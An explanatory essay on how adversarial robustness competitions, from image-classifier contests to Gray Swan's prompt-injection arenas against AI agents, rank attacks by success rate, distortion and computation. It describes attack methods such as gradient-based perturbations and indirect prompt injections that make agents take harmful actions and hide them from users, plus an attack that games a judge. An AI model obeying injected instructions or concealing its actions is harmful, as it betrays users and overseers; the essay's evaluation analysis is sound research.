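# How adversarial robustness competitions compare attacks: distortion, success rate and computation

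## Attacks, defences and the competitions that test them

In an adversarial robustness competition, participants try to make machine-learning models fail. Either other participants submit models built to resist these attacks, or the organisers supply the models. The research group Google Brain ran an early competition in 2017 that targeted image classifiers. By 2025 the security company Gray Swan was running contests against language-model agents, which are language models that can call tools to send email, edit code or buy things. Organisers rank attacks by how often they succeed, how little they change the input, or a mixture of the two, and usually cap the computation an attack may use.

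### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In a standard example, given in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a classifier correctly labels a picture "dog", then labels it "banana" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. According to the paper, a little well-chosen noise is usually enough. The attack is the procedure that produces the altered input. A defence is a model, or an addition to a model, meant to keep giving the right answer despite such alterations.

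An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the proposal that preceded the report of the same name, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) contrast a stop sign that a classifier fails to recognise with a $10 cheque that it reads as a $1,000,000 one. Targeted attacks are harder because, with 200 possible labels, only one of the 199 wrong labels counts as a success. Contests against agents are mostly targeted, since the organisers name the forbidden behaviour beforehand.

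Calling a model robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a banana, and the model would be right to change its label.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' report on the 2017 contest, distinguishes three levels of attacker access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including every parameter value, and can compute its gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's output. In the second case, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can query the model, which means sending it an input and observing the output. A query may return a probability for every class or only the winning label, and access to the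 label alone is called decision-only access. In the most restricted case, the attacker cannot query the model and usually resorts to a transfer attack, building the adversarial example on a surrogate model of their own in the hope that it fools the unseen model too. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few per cent to almost all, depending on the models and the data.

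### Two attack problems

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered input. The distortion d(x, x′) is the size of the change, p(y | x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and f(x′) is the label it outputs. A fixed-budget attack starts from a perturbation budget ε, the largest distortion the rules allow, and tries to solve

minimise p(y | x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

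A minimum-distortion attack swaps the goal and the constraint:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y.

For a targeted attack on label t, the first problem becomes "maximise p(t | x′)" and the constraint in the second becomes f(x′) = t. In every version, x′ must remain a valid image, with each pixel value between 0 and 1.

The image contests often use two distances. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Organisers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255 because image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

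The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J is the model's loss, −log p(y | x), so raising the loss lowers the probability of the right answer. The formula moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other move within an L∞ budget of ε could raise it more. Networks are only roughly linear, so iterative attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one and clip the result back inside the budget. One of the first attacks on neural networks was a minimum-distortion attack that used an optimisation routine called L-BFGS to find the smallest L2 change that produced a chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as quite slow. They also point out that rounding the pixels to 8 bits can sometimes undo the attack, because it looks for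 the smallest change that works.

The minimum distortion shows whether an attack can succeed at any given budget, whereas one fixed-budget run gives the result for one budget. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a classifier outputs "dog" when the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero and "banana" otherwise. The image (0.60, 0.45) scores 0.15, and "dog" is correct. Lowering both pixels by δ lowers the score by 3δ, and no other change of at most δ per pixel lowers it more. A perfect minimum-distortion attack under L∞ would return δ = 0.05, or 12.75/255, where the score reaches zero. A perfect fixed-budget attack with ε = 12/255 would fail, because it could lower the score only to about 0.009. With ε = 16/255, it would lower the score to about −0.038 and succeed.

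The first formula also lowers the probability of the correct label, while contests count errors, and a lower probability does not always cause an error. Among 200 labels, the correct one can still rank first with a probability of 10 per cent, or fall to second with 45 per cent if another label has 50.

### The asymmetry of the evidence

The best attack can be worked out by hand in the toy case, but generally not for a large neural network. Let r(x) be the smallest distortion that causes an error on input x. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distortion D, then r(x) ≤ D, which anyone can check by measuring the distortion and running the model. An attack that finds nothing puts no lower bound on r(x), because there may be no adversarial example within the budget or the attack may have missed one.

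If the attacker in the toy case had altered only the second pixel, with ε = 16/255, the score would have dropped from 0.15 to about 0.087 and the label would have stayed "dog". The classifier would have looked robust at a budget where a better attack breaks it.

Such misses are common, and the best-known cause is gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. According to Kurakin and colleagues, this happens when the model contains a step with no gradient, or when the gradient is zero almost everywhere or points away from the boundary between classes. Designers do this deliberately in some defences, while in others it is a by-product of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Because the boundary has barely moved, an attacker can often use a surrogate model with usable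 gradients to find examples that also fool the defended model. Brendel and colleagues say that most attacks fail because of trivial side effects of this kind. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) cites earlier work which found that many defences published at a single conference that year depended on manipulated gradients, and that an attacker who knew about the manipulation could readily undo it.

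A successful attack proves a weakness only in one model, on one input, for an attacker with the stated access. If the forbidden output is an action or a piece of text, the result also depends on a judge (a program, model or person) having decided correctly that the attack worked. A success is weaker evidence about the attack itself. Kurakin and colleagues observe that when a researcher's new attack beats a defence, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the attack is strong or the researcher implemented the defence badly.

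### Why hold a competition

Machine learning researchers ordinarily test a model by measuring its errors on data drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Kurakin and colleagues argue that this test no longer works when there is an attacker, who will send inputs from a distribution the defender does not know. Researchers can test a defence against one attack, or a whole suite prepared in advance, and still learn little, because the next attack may work in a way they did not anticipate. A mathematical proof of robustness would remove this uncertainty, but deep networks are hard to analyse theoretically.

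Brendel and colleagues place competitions in between, since independent teams write the attacks and both attackers and defenders have an incentive to win. They compare this to cryptography, where the real test of a scheme is how well it withstands attacks designed specifically against it.

People who test language models have since made much the same argument. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because they use predefined behaviours and attacks that do not adapt to the defence. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, note that recent adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence, get past defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0 per cent.

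I think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but it removes only one problem.

In a contest, competing teams rather than the defence's authors choose the attacks. But a defence that survives has withstood only the attacks those teams managed to build under the contest's rules, so the rules matter a good deal, and organisers have written very different ones.

### Four sets of rules

For the contest at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS), Google Brain set up separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on a set of images, then every defence on the results. Attacks could not query the defences, so attackers had to rely on transfer from other models. The organisers collected new photographs compatible with ImageNet, a standard image collection, to stop teams from fitting their programs to familiar pictures. They released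 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew an L∞ budget, ε, for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Sharma and colleagues say the budget could be any whole number from 4 to 16, but the organisers' report lists only those four values. Each attack program received ε, and the organisers projected its output back into the allowed range, so exceeding the budget gained nothing. A program had 500 seconds per batch, on a machine that had an NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics processor, according to Sharma and colleagues. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and the organisers scaled the totals from 0 to 1.

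A follow-up contest, CAAD 2018, kept nearly the same rules but changed the limits on distortion and computation time. Sharma and colleagues report that it fixed the distortion budget at 32/255, twice the previous maximum, and allowed 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images. Entrants therefore had one second per image instead of five, though on a newer processor.

Brendel and colleagues designed the Adversarial Vision Challenge, held at NeurIPS 2018, partly in response to the 2017 rules. Attackers who cannot query a model have to produce generic adversarial examples, which Brendel and colleagues considered much easier to defend against than an attack aimed at one model. Their contest gave attackers decision-only access with at most 1,000 queries per image, and the interface returned an error if an attack exceeded that limit. The images followed the Tiny ImageNet format, with 64 by 64 pixels and 200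 classes.

Attacks searched for the smallest L2 distortion that caused an error, with no fixed limit ε. An attack's score was its median distortion over the test images and the five strongest models, and lower was better. To score a model, the organisers took the smallest distortion that any of the five strongest attacks had achieved on each image, then the median over the images, and higher was better. When an attack failed, they substituted a uniform grey image, which is a large distortion from almost any photograph. An attack had 900 seconds for ten images on a K80 GPU, and a model had 40 milliseconds for each image.

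Some other rules closed loopholes for defenders. A model always had to return the same label for the same input. It could keep no memory between inputs, since it might otherwise store images from before an attack and recognise replayed versions. If a model produced an error on a legitimate input, that input counted as adversarial.

The restriction to five opponents was meant to limit computation. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, a full evaluation would take 2 × 10⁹ queries. Brendel and colleagues estimated that, at 40 milliseconds per query, this would take up to 925 days on one graphics processor. They instead ran knockout rounds, starting with ten images and dropping the weaker half each time, which cut the maximum to 82 days. The final scoring used 500 secret images.

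*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with no defence track. Tsinghua University and Alibaba ran it alongside a workshop at CVPR 2021, a computer-vision conference, and chose the target models from published work. They used only adversarially trained models, partly because these give the same answer every time and have gradients an attack can compute. Attacks were untargeted and had white-box access, but could use only the logits, a network's raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The L∞ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

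The computation rules were the most detailed of these contests. An attack had to average fewer than 100 gradient calculations and fewer than 200 forward predictions per image. Each gradient calculation also counted as a forward prediction, because computing a gradient requires running the model forwards first. A submission had to finish on all the models within three hours on a Tesla V100 processor. The organisers' baseline, a standard 100-step iterative attack, took less than two hours. The score was the misclassification rate averaged over the models.

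In the first stage the organisers tested attacks on 15 known models, with 1,000 images from each collection. The best 100 teams went on to a stage with 15 secret models, and the best 20 of those went on to a final with the same secret models and 10,000 images from each collection. In these later stages the submitted programs had white-box access to the models, but the teams had to write them without knowing which models they would attack.

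In Gray Swan's contests, human participants carry out the attacks. Its Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its 44 scenarios, 22 models under anonymous names, and new behaviours in four waves. Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or through indirect prompt injection, by placing hostile instructions in data that the agent reads. The organisers set no distortion limit, and one would be hard to define because a participant writing a message has no original text to stay close to.

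Gray Swan's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, bans automation tools and attempts to identify the models, and requires the model itself to generate most of the harmful content. It states no limit on the number of attempts. AI judges gave immediate verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government AI safety institutes. Each participant could score one success, or "break", per model and behaviour, and ties went to the faster participant. Of the $171,800 in prizes, $86,000 went to leaderboards of total breaks and $45,000 to pools shared in proportion to breaks. Another $25,800 was for the first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a wave. The rest was for newcomers and people who found agents refusing harmless requests.

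Gray Swan's next large agent contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, set a narrower task. Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer screen. Participants controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to cause, but not the full definitions of the agent's tools. The agent then had a single turn. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the concealment from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, each of which had to score above 7. Participants could make several attempts before submitting one for judgement. Dziemian and colleagues compared the 13 models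 by successful attacks divided by total attempts.

The newest contest in the series is Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The models have their guardrails on and run in simulated environments that Gray Swan monitors. A human participant must direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it should not.

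Side by side, the main rules for attackers were these:

| Competition | Access | Limit on distortion | Limit on computation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | No queries | L∞ of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255 | 500 seconds per 100 images | Share of image–defence pairs fooled |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Winning label only | None; the attack minimises L2 | 1,000 queries per image; 900 seconds per 10 images | Median L2 distortion against the five strongest models |
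| CVPR 2021 | White-box, through the logits | L∞ of 8/255 (CIFAR-10) or 4/255 (ImageNet) | On average, under 100 gradient and 200 forward calls per image; 3 hours in total | Mean misclassification rate over all models |
| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | Conversation with anonymised agents, or text in data they read | None | No automation; no stated cap on attempts | Breaks, counted once per participant, model and behaviour |
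| Gray Swan Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Prior conversation, target action and agent's response | None on wording; text goes in one fixed place | One agent turn per attempt | For models, successes divided by attempts |

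## How success is counted

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a stated total, and organisers have to define both. This is fairly straightforward for image classifiers, because the inputs form a fixed list and a program can compare two labels. Contests against language models have no fixed list of attempts and often no label to compare. A single contest has produced rates from about 3 per cent to 100 per cent.

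### Wrong labels

At NIPS 2017, Kurakin and colleagues scored an untargeted attack a as

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [d(a(x_k)) ≠ y_k].

The sums run over every defence d in a set D and every image k from 1 to N. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of image–defence pairs that ended in a wrong label. For a targeted attack, the statement becomes d(a(x_k, t_k)) = t_k, where t_k is the label the attack had to produce. The winning untargeted attack earned 410,363 points, a score of 0.7816. Dividing the points by the score gives 525,000 pairs, or 5,000 images against 105 defences. The best targeted attack scored 0.402.

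An attack that crashed or ran out of time on an image scored zero for it, because the organisers' formula treated every defence as labelling a missing image correctly. A low score could therefore mean a weak attack or a slow one. The third-placed untargeted attack took a median of 497 seconds per batch, just under the limit of 500.

The organisers dropped from D any defence that did not process all the images, because counting a crash as a wrong label would have let attackers earn points for images that broke the defender's software. When scoring the defences, they also ignored attacks that failed on some inputs.

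The formula does not check whether the defence labelled the original image correctly, so an attack that returned every image unchanged would still score the defences' ordinary error rate. Let c be the share of original images that a model mislabels, and s the share of correctly labelled images that the attack causes it to mislabel. If the attack never corrects an existing error, its score against that model is c + (1 − c)s. For example, if a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 original images and the attack causes it to mislabel half of the other 900, the score is 55 per cent, although the attack succeeded on only 50 per cent of the correctly labelled images. Against a model that mislabels 300 of the originals, the same 50 per cent success rate gives a score of 65 per cent.

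Including images that were already mislabelled before the attack in the success count makes little difference to the ranking of attacks within one contest, since they all face the same defences and get credit for the same existing errors. It matters more when comparing models, or success rates from different contests. Kurakin and colleagues note that some defences increase robustness but seriously reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and a count of wrong labels combines those errors with the ones the attack causes. Calculating the success rate only over images that were labelled correctly before the attack isolates the attack's effect.

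Attacks at NIPS 2017 probably gained few points from images that the classifiers would have misclassified anyway. The organisers labelled their new photographs with an existing ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which should favour pictures that such classifiers get right. Targeted attacks gained almost nothing from these errors, because an error counted for them only if the wrong label happened to be the target.

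### Attempts, submissions and tasks

A person attacking an agent can usually try again, on whichever model and task they like. The organisers can then divide by all the attempts, by the attempts that participants put forward for a verdict, or by the tasks. The two large Gray Swan contests give these rates:

| Denominator | Agent challenge, 2025 | Injection competition, published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
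| All attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attempts submitted for a verdict | – | 12.8% |
| User sessions | 12.7% | – |
| Tasks, each counted as broken after one success | 100% for every model | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Tasks, with 10 queries from a selected set of attacks | Near 100% for most models | – |

Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1,800,000 attempts for the 2025 challenge, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and elsewhere reports rates between 1.47 and 6.49 per cent for the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent for the same contest, and defines the rate as successes divided by "user sessions" for each model. No average of the models' rates reported by Gray Swan can reach 12.7 per cent, so the denominators must differ. If the 12.7 per cent pools all the sessions, there were about 490,000 of them, with between three and four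 attempts in each on average. If it is an average of the models' separate rates, the number of sessions cannot be calculated from it.

In a talk on the company's contests, Zou cites both a 4 per cent success rate, or one violation in every 25 chats, and a 100 per cent success rate. These figures can both be correct because participants in the 2025 challenge broke every model on every target behaviour, but mostly after a great many failures.

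The session rates are still useful for comparisons within the contest. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively.

Dziemian and colleagues define their units more carefully for the later injection competition. An attempt, also called a chat, is one run of an attack against one agent. It becomes a submission only if the participant asks for a verdict after seeing the response. After removing exact duplicates for the same model and task, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes from 464 people.

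The headline success rates are calculated per attempt, so an attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failure, whatever the agent did. The success rate per submission has a different weakness, because it depends on how well participants recognise their own successes. About seven in eight submissions failed, although participants had seen the agent's response before submitting.

The choice of measure changes how far apart the models look. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes Gemini 17 times as vulnerable. Counted by task, Gemini was a little under three times as vulnerable, because participants broke Opus on 13 of 37 tasks and Gemini on all 37. The organisers excluded four pilot-round tasks from the original 41. The number of broken tasks can only rise with more attempts, and participants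 made more attempts on Gemini. They also broke DeepSeek V3.1 on every task it was given, but it was given only 29 because it cannot read images and so missed the computer-screen scenarios.

The success rate per attempt also depends on where participants spend their attempts. The 50 most active participants produced about 88 per cent of the activity. Attacks succeeded more often against tool-using agents (4.82 per cent) than against computer-screen agents (3.13 per cent) or coding agents (2.51 per cent). Gemini showed the reverse pattern, at 16.2 per cent on computer screens and 8.9 per cent on tool use, so its overall rate would have been higher if participants had spent more of their attempts on screens. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate, which supports the broad order of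 the models. They warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, partly through a contest in which human participants attempted the same task with and without a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard, a filter that looks for hostile instructions, and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it. With a different defence, Spotlighting, the success rate rose from 28.8 to 43.7 per cent. More plausibly than the filter more than doubling the model's weakness, different people attacked the two versions, or people reused on one version what had worked on the other. The success rate per submission in an open contest depends on the attackers as well as the target.

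### From one try to many

Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low rate is a real risk for agents that read thousands of outside inputs a day. The usual way to put a number on this is to suppose that every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k tries is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 per cent, this gives 39 per cent after 100 tries and 99 per cent after 1,000.

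For a single task, those figures are probably too high. Suppose that the 13 tasks on which participants broke Opus are the only breakable ones, and that tries are spread evenly over all 37. The average of 0.5 per cent then comes from a rate of 0.5 × 37/13, or about 1.4 per cent, on the 13 tasks and zero on the rest. For a task picked at random, the chance of a break within k tries becomes

(13/37) · (1 − (1 − 0.014)^k),

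which is about 27 per cent after 100 tries and 35 per cent after 1,000. More tries cannot take it past 13/37.

The tasks were not all equally easy to break. About 12,000 attempts over 37 tasks is an average of 324 per task. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, whatever the task, a task would have about a one in five chance of withstanding 324 attempts, and about 7 tasks would have stayed unbroken, but 24 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, and some of the 24 may have stayed unbroken because few people tried them, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

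However, an unbroken task may still be breakable. If 324 independent tries at a task all fail, its success rate could still be as high as 0.9 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The 35 per cent ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that the other 24 tasks are impossible, which the contest did not establish. The 39 and 99 per cent figures are firmer upper limits, because with independent tries and a fixed average success rate, the chance of breaking a randomly chosen task is greatest when all the tasks are equally easy.

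It is also doubtful that attempts are independent, because attackers learn from failures and reuse what works. In the injection competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A constant chance of success could produce that pattern, but so could participants moving on to new tasks after breaking old ones. For several models, successes began to grow faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies by then and were reusing them.

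All the models in these two contests date from 2025 or earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the injection arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. For newer models, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays benchmark figures from Anthropic for success within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38 per cent. The real figure is about half that, as one would expect if some cases are easy and many are hard.

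Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases within 15 attempts. Without the number of attempts, "3.1 per cent" and "2.0 per cent" would make the two models look nearly equal, when their rates at 15 attempts differ tenfold. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the gap is wide.

The near-100 per cent result from the 2025 challenge also counts success within k tries. The organisers collected 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded, taking up to five for each pair of model and behaviour, and ran them against 19 models. Attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours with one query, depending on the model, and the rate approached 100 per cent for most models with ten. Each try drew on roughly 107 proven attacks per behaviour, so the result shows how quickly someone who already has these attacks will succeed. The 3.4 per cent success rate across all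 attempts suggests that an attacker starting without them would need far more tries.

A "try" needs a definition because it may be a single message or a long conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed commercial models, found that the models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under multi-message attacks.

### Who decides that an attack worked

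When an attack's goal is to make an agent take a particular action, a program can check whether it succeeded. In the injection competition, the program compared the agent's tool calls and their arguments with the target call. For coding agents, it checked for the target command or a change to the expected file, and for computer-screen agents, it checked for a particular click or web address. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest between 22 teams with a similar rule: an attack wins only if the unsafe outcome appears in a specific field of the defender's structured answer.

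Programs of this kind are consistent, but they check only for what the rule literally describes and can miss the same harm caused in another way. Nasr and colleagues found cases where their automatic check failed, and they used human judges to settle appeals.

It is harder to write a program that checks whether an agent's reply hides the attack from the user, so Dziemian and colleagues also used a language model as a judge. The model read the agent's final turn but not the attacker's text. In the rubric for one coding task, an agent that ran the command but sounded faintly uneasy about it would score between 4 and 6 out of 10, and the attack would fail. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both a program and the model, 7 used only a program, and 2 used only the model.

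The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. It is unclear whether a score of exactly 7 passes, because the printed rubrics label scores of 7 and 8 "Success", but the stated rule requires a score above 7 on every criterion.

The concealment test widens the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 from about eightfold to 17-fold. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and then satisfied the model judge in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives an overall attack success rate of 8.5 per cent. Opus 4.5 satisfied the judge in 23.7 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its overall rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. Counting actions alone is better for some purposes, because an agent that wires money to a stranger does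 harm even if it then tells the user.

Judge errors do most damage when real successes are rare. If s is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the recorded rate is

ts + f(1 − s).

Suppose the judge accepts every real success but wrongly counts 0.5 per cent of failures as successes. About one in twenty recorded successes is then false for a model with a true attack success rate of 8.5 per cent, compared with about half for a model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent.

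Appeals could correct only some scoring mistakes in the 2025 challenge, because participants had no reason to appeal when a failed attack was counted as a success. The organisers later filtered the successes with a stricter model judge before selecting attacks for the benchmark.

An attacker may also learn to fool the judge without affecting the target. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated attack that learned from a numerical score. It raised the score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. They therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

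An attack can fail because the agent rejects a hostile instruction or because it misses the instruction entirely, and a success rate alone cannot distinguish the two. On the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, indirect attacks succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time against OSS-120B and 58 to 59 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4. OSS-120B did better despite weaker safety training because its limited context led it to miss the injected text. By contrast, *DTap* attributes the rate of 9.5 to 12.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 to strong resistance.

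Finally, the same attack on a language model can work on one run and fail on the next, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many did not work again even on the model they had originally broken, though at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. The contest had judged each attack once per model, which the organisers say was impractical to avoid at that scale but may be unreliable. A single success cannot distinguish an attack that works nine times in ten from one that works one time in ten. Some of the recorded failures would also have succeeded on a second run. The Adversarial Vision Challenge avoided the problem by requiring models to give the same label every time.

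### Unequal bars

Success rates are comparable only if the attacks had to meet the same criterion. Nasr and colleagues tested human and automated attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks such as handling workplace messages and travel bookings. In the human contest, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's task. Automated attacks needed only the attacker's task. An injection that made the agent drop the user's request and obey the attacker would therefore have counted as a success only in the automated tests.

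To account for this difference, the researchers count a human attack as successful in the main paper if it achieved the attacker's task, whether or not it met the contest's other requirement. This makes the criterion equal after the fact, but the effort remains unequal because participants spent the contest looking for attacks that did both. The appendix still reports success rates for each challenge from the contest's own verdicts, so those rates reflect the stricter criterion.

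The prizes also affected the denominator of the success rate. For a successful attack, participants earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read) in their submissions, and the participant with the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Participants who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and every shortened version that failed lowered the success rate.

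The right criterion depends on what the attacker wants. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-using agents, uses the stricter one and counts an automated attack as a success only if the agent carries out the attacker's command while still pursuing the user's goal. This suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it is too strict for one who only wants to delete files, since that attack can succeed even if the agent abandons the user's goal.

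Nasr and colleagues also compared human participants with an automated search. On the 29 scenarios both attempted, humans succeeded on 100 per cent and the search on 69 per cent. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

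## How distortion is measured

Image contests use a distance between the original image x and the altered image x′ to measure how much the attacker changed the input, which a success rate does not reflect. The choice of distance can determine which attack ranks first. The ranking also depends on how organisers average the distances, how they penalise failed attacks, and whether they measure before or after rounding the pixel values.

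### Four norms

Write δ = x′ − x for the list of changes, with δᵢ the change to the i-th pixel value. In this notation, L2 is √(Σδᵢ²) and L∞ is max|δᵢ|. Two other measures are also in common use:

- L0 is the number of values that changed.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.

Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.

Suppose three attacks all fool a classifier on a black-and-white photograph of 100 pixels. Attack A changes one pixel by 0.5, attack B changes nine pixels by 0.1 each, and attack C changes all 100 by 0.04.

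| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 100 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

A ranks first under L0 and L1, B under L2, and C under L∞. L2 squares each change, which gives one big change more weight relative to many small ones, so A drops from first under L1 to last under L2.

The L∞ distance between two images limits the L2 distance but does not determine it. With n pixel values, L2 can be at most √n times L∞. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 8.1. An attacker could reach the same L2 distance by changing only about 22 pixels from black to white. The L∞ budgets of the 2017 contest and the L2 scores of the 2018 contest are therefore not comparable, even for images of the same size.

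Real attacks swap places in the same way. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced an "elastic-net" attack that minimises

c · f(x′) + β · L1(δ) + L2(δ)².

Here f is positive while the model scores another label above the target and zero once the target scores highest, and c and β are weights. With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-distortion attack for L2. With β above zero, each step resets any pixel value that has changed by β or less to its original value and moves the others back towards theirs by β, so the attack makes fewer but larger changes.

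On 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target label for each, the following attacks all succeeded every time. Their average distortions were:

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, keeping the result with the smallest L1 | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.170 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.62 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| Iterative fast gradient, L∞ version | 33.30 | 0.68 | 0.018 |

Each attack produces the least distortion in the norm it was designed to minimize. The order within each column was the same on ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average image from the iterative attack would meet the L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) that the CVPR 2021 contest set for CIFAR-10, but the average images from the other two attacks would not. This is little evidence of those two attacks' quality, since neither was designed to keep L∞ small.

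A single setting can produce much of the difference in measured distortion. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 distortion fell from 22.6 to 13.6, while L2 rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and L∞ from 0.51 to 0.85. The target label also affects distortion. With β = 0, the average L2 distortion was 1.37 for the easiest wrong label, 1.95 for a random one and 2.51 for the hardest. The average distortion of a targeted attack therefore means little unless the organisers say how they picked the targets.

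### What a norm misses

Organisers limit distortion so that the altered picture still shows a person the same thing as the original and, preferably, looks untouched. A norm is a weak proxy for either, because it ignores where the changes fall. Viewers notice speckles in a clear sky sooner than the same speckles on gravel. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) report in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* that user studies have found norms largely unsuitable for judging what people can see, and that more sophisticated measures also have limits.

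Their attack links neighbouring pixels that have similar colours in the original picture and forces the changes to linked pixels to be similar. The perturbation is then smooth across a sky but can change abruptly at the edge of a roof. In one published example, the smooth version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had a larger L2 distortion than the ordinary version, so a ranking by L2 would have put it second. Yet the researchers describe its perturbation as totally invisible, even after processing that magnifies local contrast and exposes the patterns left by a range of popular attacks. The researchers judged visibility themselves, on selected pictures, so the example shows that rankings by L2 and by visibility can differ, but not how often they do.

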